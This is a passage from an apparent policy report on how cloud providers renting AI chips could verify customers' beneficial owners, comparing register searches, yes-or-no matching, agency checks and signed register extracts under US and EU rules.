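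The main weakness of LEIs is coverage. Fewer companies worldwide have an LEI than are on the British register alone, and some records are out of date because their holders stopped renewing them. A company can also decline to name its parent, for example because of legal obstacles or because the parent does not consolidate its accounts. The provider could require an LEI for large contracts, since one costs a legitimate company little. A customer that named no parent would then at least have to explain why.

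Commercial databases combine company registers, securities filings, sanctions lists and news, so a provider does not have to search each country separately. Many also keep records of past owners and alert subscribers to changes. In Megaspeed's case, the name history and news reports would probably have been more useful than the current shareholder. But these databases cannot include FinCEN's data, and much of what they contain originally came from companies' own filings. Federal inspectors general, who look for fraud in government programs, told GAO that they had trouble identifying beneficial owners from federal, state and commercial data.

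The provider can also require documents from the customer. For the Delaware customer, these would include the LLC's operating agreement, which normally sets out the members' rights, and proof of where the company's money comes from. A customer with a parent company should supply shareholder registers for each level of ownership, voting agreements and the parent's consolidated accounts. These documents can cover jurisdictions that public records do not, including the Cayman Islands, and can show who controls the customer as well as who owns it.

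A notary who certifies a shareholder register usually confirms only that the copy is genuine or that the signer is who they claim to be. The certificate does not rule out a private agreement like the one between Anna Vale and her lawyer. An auditor can likewise approve a company's accounts as fair without establishing who ultimately controls it, so the clean audit opinions that Liang reports Megaspeed received in recent years do not settle that question.

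Documents are more useful when the customer has something to lose by lying. The provider can make the customer sign a statement that nobody else owns or controls it, and reserve the right to cut off service if the statement is false. For a large order, the provider can also require payment from the customer's own bank account and ask who funded that account. Vale can get her lawyer to sign a form, but if she supplies the millions of dollars for the chips, she also has to explain why he is spending her money.

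## Ways to let cloud providers use government ownership data

A government could let cloud providers search its ownership register. It could also confirm the names that a customer has declared, have an agency check the customer, or give companies certified copies of their own entries to show providers. Under current US rules, only an agency check could give a provider any information about an ordinary American company, because the agency can use sources other than the register.

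| Design | Legal change in the United States | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Search by cloud providers | Congress adds them to the CTA's list of recipients | Partly from research on AI computing |
| Yes-or-no matching | Congress allows it, or FinCEN stretches its power to authorize disclosure | An inference from Social Security number checks |
| Agency check | A rule makes providers send names, and FinCEN lets the agency reply | Mostly from research on AI computing and a draft bill |
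| Certified extract | FinCEN creates the service, perhaps with Congress's approval | An inference from EU banking rules and a proposal for AI-run companies |

### What researchers on AI computing have proposed

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that providers verify customers' information partly by checking "domestic and international government registries". They thought this was feasible because companies already collect ownership details for their banks, and the financial industry has experience checking them. They also expected FinCEN's registry, which was about to open, to make it harder to hide behind shell companies.

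The paper didn't explain how cloud providers would get the right to search. Two months after it came out, FinCEN published an access rule that didn't include them.

Later work has focused on what providers should check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks on large customers that include beneficial ownership. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require identity checks on anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* says such checks are probably feasible for large customers, but warns that customers can fake much of the information providers routinely collect. When a well-funded customer may be hiding its identity, it suggests that providers commission intelligence reports on the customer's owners, as banks sometimes do for risky clients.

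### Letting providers search

Congress could add large cloud providers to the businesses that may receive FinCEN's data. With a customer's consent, a provider would then get a copy of the customer's current entry, as FinCEN planned for banks. The EU could give providers similar access by recognizing compliance with export controls as a legitimate interest.

This design would give providers the most information. If Brightwater told a provider that the lawyer was its only owner but its register entry also named Anna Vale, the provider would see the difference immediately. Birth dates would help the provider tell apart people with the same name.

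It would also give private companies the most personal data, so Congress would have to decide which providers qualify. Egan and Heim suggested applying their scheme only to customers using as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of AI models in 2023, and it would be too narrow for the November 2026 export rule, which appears to count smaller customers' combined use. A test based on how much computing power the provider can supply would fit that rule better.

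Many of the data centers that need the information are also outside the United States. Congress would have to let FinCEN send confidential data to private companies in countries such as Malaysia, which would be much harder to justify than giving it to an American bank.

A right to search ownership registers wouldn't ensure that cloud providers used it, so they would probably also need a legal duty to check, with penalties for ignoring it. Egan and Heim describe how few US banks complied with their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators failed to enforce them. Reporting increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

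### Answering yes or no

A matching service would reveal less. The provider would send the names and birth dates its customer had declared, and the registry would report only whether they matched the customer's entry.

The US government already runs a service like this for Social Security numbers. Congress ordered it in a 2018 banking law, and it opened to new users in February 2022 with no end date. The Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* explains that a financial institution first gets a person's written consent, which can be electronic. It then submits the person's name, date of birth and number. The system returns a yes or no, and indicates which item failed to match and if the agency's records show that the person has died.

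Only financial institutions and businesses connected with them, such as their service providers, may use the service. They must certify at least every two years that they are following the law. They can use it only for credit transactions or other purposes for which US law allows companies to obtain credit reports.

The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) reported 21 participating users and projected 68 million checks a year. Annual fees range from $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks to about $5.9 million for up to 200 million. A user that made all the checks its fee covered would pay 51 cents per check in the lowest tier and 3 cents in the highest. The service had cost about $66.3 million to build and run through fiscal year 2024, and the agency expected operating costs to fall to about $4 million a year.

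An older version of the service is a closer precedent for cloud providers. The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Verification Transaction Fee Increase* (2023) describes it as open to private businesses and government agencies that enroll and obtain signed consent. Ordinary companies have therefore been able to check a claim against confidential federal records without seeing them. The agency makes these disclosures under the Privacy Act, which lets agencies share a person's records with that person's consent. The CTA has no general exception for consent, so Congress would probably have to create one.

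An ownership service would need different questions. It should take the full list of owners that customer C declares and confirm it only if C's register entry names nobody else. If a provider asked only whether C's founder, F, was a beneficial owner, the answer would be yes even if the entry also named Vale. The service would also have to ignore American owners, whom foreign companies no longer report. Otherwise, an honest company that declared an American owner would fail the check.

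A dishonest user could submit one name after another until the service confirmed a match. Requiring the company's consent, charging for each attempt and limiting the number of attempts would make this difficult. The service could also send the details of a failed match to the company and tell the provider only that the list was wrong.

A confirmation from FinCEN would be weaker evidence than one from the Social Security Administration, because Social Security issues the numbers it checks, while FinCEN has only the information the company filed.

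The cost per check could also be much higher. If an ownership service cost $4 million a year and handled 10,000 checks in that time, each check would cost $400. That is trivial for a customer renting hundreds of AI chips but far too much for one with a small account. Sharing the service with banks would spread the cost.

### Having an agency check the names

A provider could send BIS the names of its customer and the customer's declared owners instead of consulting the register itself. BIS would check them against FinCEN's registry and its own records, then tell the provider to go ahead, ask for more evidence or refuse.

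This design has the most support in writing about AI computing. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) argues that providers should verify their customers and report the information to federal authorities. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents. An ownership register would have been little help, because a university does not normally have shareholders. An agency that received customers' names might have noticed, unless the university had used an intermediary.

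Gottheimer (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, drafted a bill that would do part of this. US cloud providers would verify their foreign customers and inform the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a category from the tax code. The Commerce Department would work with those agencies to determine whether such customers were using the service for malicious cyber activity, and would ban those that were. It would also study whether customers could be screened in advance.

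The bill doesn't mention beneficial owners or FinCEN's registry. A provider would also have to recognize a suspicious connection before reporting it. If Brightwater named only the lawyer, the provider would see no connection and report nothing. An agency check would catch more if providers had to send the names of all large customers, including those that looked ordinary.

BIS would need an agreement with FinCEN to search the registry and FinCEN's permission to give providers an answer. The two agencies may have more reason to cooperate than they used to, because BIS says the Treasury, FinCEN's department, wrote and directed the November remote-access rule with the National Security Council. That rule makes data centers look for ownership information that the Treasury has stopped collecting from most companies.

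An agency could combine the registry with intelligence, tips and export license applications, which might reveal parent companies that the registry leaves out. With customer C, for instance, BIS might already know about the listed company L from another case.

A central check would also make it harder for a customer to divide its work among several providers, a problem that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch this, but worried that antitrust law might restrict sharing between competitors. One technique they mention, private set intersection, lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. BIS would receive the names from every provider, so it could compare them itself.

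The main weakness is that BIS would have to answer quickly and accurately. A provider could lose the contract while waiting for a slow answer, and a wrong answer could cut off an innocent customer that cannot see the evidence against it. Overseas data centers might also break local privacy law by sending their customers' names to the US government. Egan and Heim propose a smaller version, in which a government team investigates and spot-checks some of the companies seeking large amounts of computing power. This would require fewer staff, but it could miss front companies that the team did not check.

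### Letting the customer supply a certified extract

A customer could ask the register for a dated copy of its own entry and send it to the cloud provider. The register would add a digital signature, a code that only the register can produce but anyone can check. If Brightwater replaced the lawyer's name in the document, the signature would no longer match.

EU companies will soon need extracts or proof of registration for their banks, so a cloud provider could ask for the same document without any change in the law. An American provider can already ask for a copy of a customer's FinCEN filing, but it cannot tell whether FinCEN received the same version. FinCEN's signature on the copy would confirm that it did.

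*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of companies run by AI agents, which would record who owns each company and the public keys needed to check its signatures. It estimates that each check would take about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The paper is about AI-run companies rather than cloud customers, but the same technique would suit a provider that opens accounts within minutes.

An extract also works across borders. A data center in Malaysia would not need the right to search a European register, because the customer would choose to disclose the information.

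The customer also chooses when to request the extract. If Vale planned to buy Brightwater from an honest founder, she could have the founder obtain an extract just before the sale. Extracts should therefore expire within days, or the register should let providers check whether an entry has changed since the extract was issued. Even then, Brightwater's extract would not cover Corran, which might be in a country that issues no extracts.

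### What still fails if US companies do not report

Search, matching and extracts work only if the customer has an entry in the register. The table shows what each design could offer for four kinds of customer under current US rules.

| Customer | Search, matching or extract | Agency check |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company with a foreign owner | Nothing | Whatever the agency knows from other sources |
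| Singaporean company not registered in any US state | Nothing from the US registry | Whatever the agency knows from other sources |
| Singaporean company registered in California, with a foreign owner | The owner's name, or confirmation of it | The owner's name and other sources |
| Singaporean company registered in California, with an American owner | Only the company's own details | The company's details and other sources |

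Few foreign companies have filed, so opening the registry to cloud providers would help verify only a few customers. If the states suing the Treasury got the original rule restored, the designs would work for many Delaware companies, but not for the unregistered Singaporean company.

Until then, a matching service would have to distinguish "no match" from "no entry", because otherwise an honest Delaware company with no entry would appear to have lied.

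FinCEN could address the gap by accepting voluntary reports from exempt companies. A provider could then require a report from any Delaware customer that wanted a large number of chips, without millions of small businesses having to file. But Vale could still name the lawyer in its report, and Congress might need to clarify that the CTA's penalties for false reports apply to companies that file voluntarily.

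### Objections to wider access

Cloud companies have resisted collecting more personal information. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reports that executives at Amazon and other companies opposed the Biden administration's plan for customer checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which criticized such checks as conflicting with privacy rules.

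An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that identity checks would not let the government see what customers do in the cloud, and would formalize what providers already do in certain cases. This is a good answer to fears about customers' code and data, but it does less for the owners, whose personal details would end up in more companies' files. Egan and Heim's list of details for each owner includes a home address and a government identification number, which would be valuable to a thief. Matching limits this risk best because the provider learns no new names, although it still has to protect those the customer gave it.

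Another objection is that governments collected the data for one purpose and would now use it for another. In the United States, the CTA already allows federal agencies to use the data for national security, so export control would not extend that use much. Commercial misuse is a more serious concern, because big cloud companies often compete with their customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) proposes banning providers from using non-public data to copy customers' products. Ownership records could also show a provider who was backing a rival start-up. Congress could limit permitted uses, as it did for checks of Social Security numbers, but later governments can widen them. FinCEN's November 2026 proposal on the information banks collect about owners includes changes relating to immigration status, according to WilmerHale.

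The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services at scale. It wanted the government to promote good cybersecurity practices instead. The Chamber may well be right about hackers who rent a few cheap servers under stolen names. Its argument is weaker for large chip orders, which involve fewer customers and, as Egan and Heim point out, usually require negotiations with a sales team. Limiting checks to those orders would spare most small firms. Much of the burden of a register comes from filing, and giving cloud providers access would not change that.

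Wider access could also lead providers to mistake a signed extract or an official "yes" for proof of ownership. The reply could warn against this, but the legal consequences of a match would matter more. Many providers would stop investigating after a match if it protected them from penalties, while some might not bother to check if it gave them no protection. A reasonable compromise would be to count a match in a provider's favor only if the provider had also checked independent evidence, such as who was paying for the account.

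Finally, a check can tip off a customer that it is under suspicion. Asking every large customer for consent or an extract at the same stage would avoid this, because the request would be routine. The problem is harder to avoid when an agency tells a provider to refuse a customer. Vale could apply through several companies, see which were accepted, and use those. The agency could instead let a suspicious account open with limited access while it investigated, but the provider would then be renting chips to a customer the government suspected.
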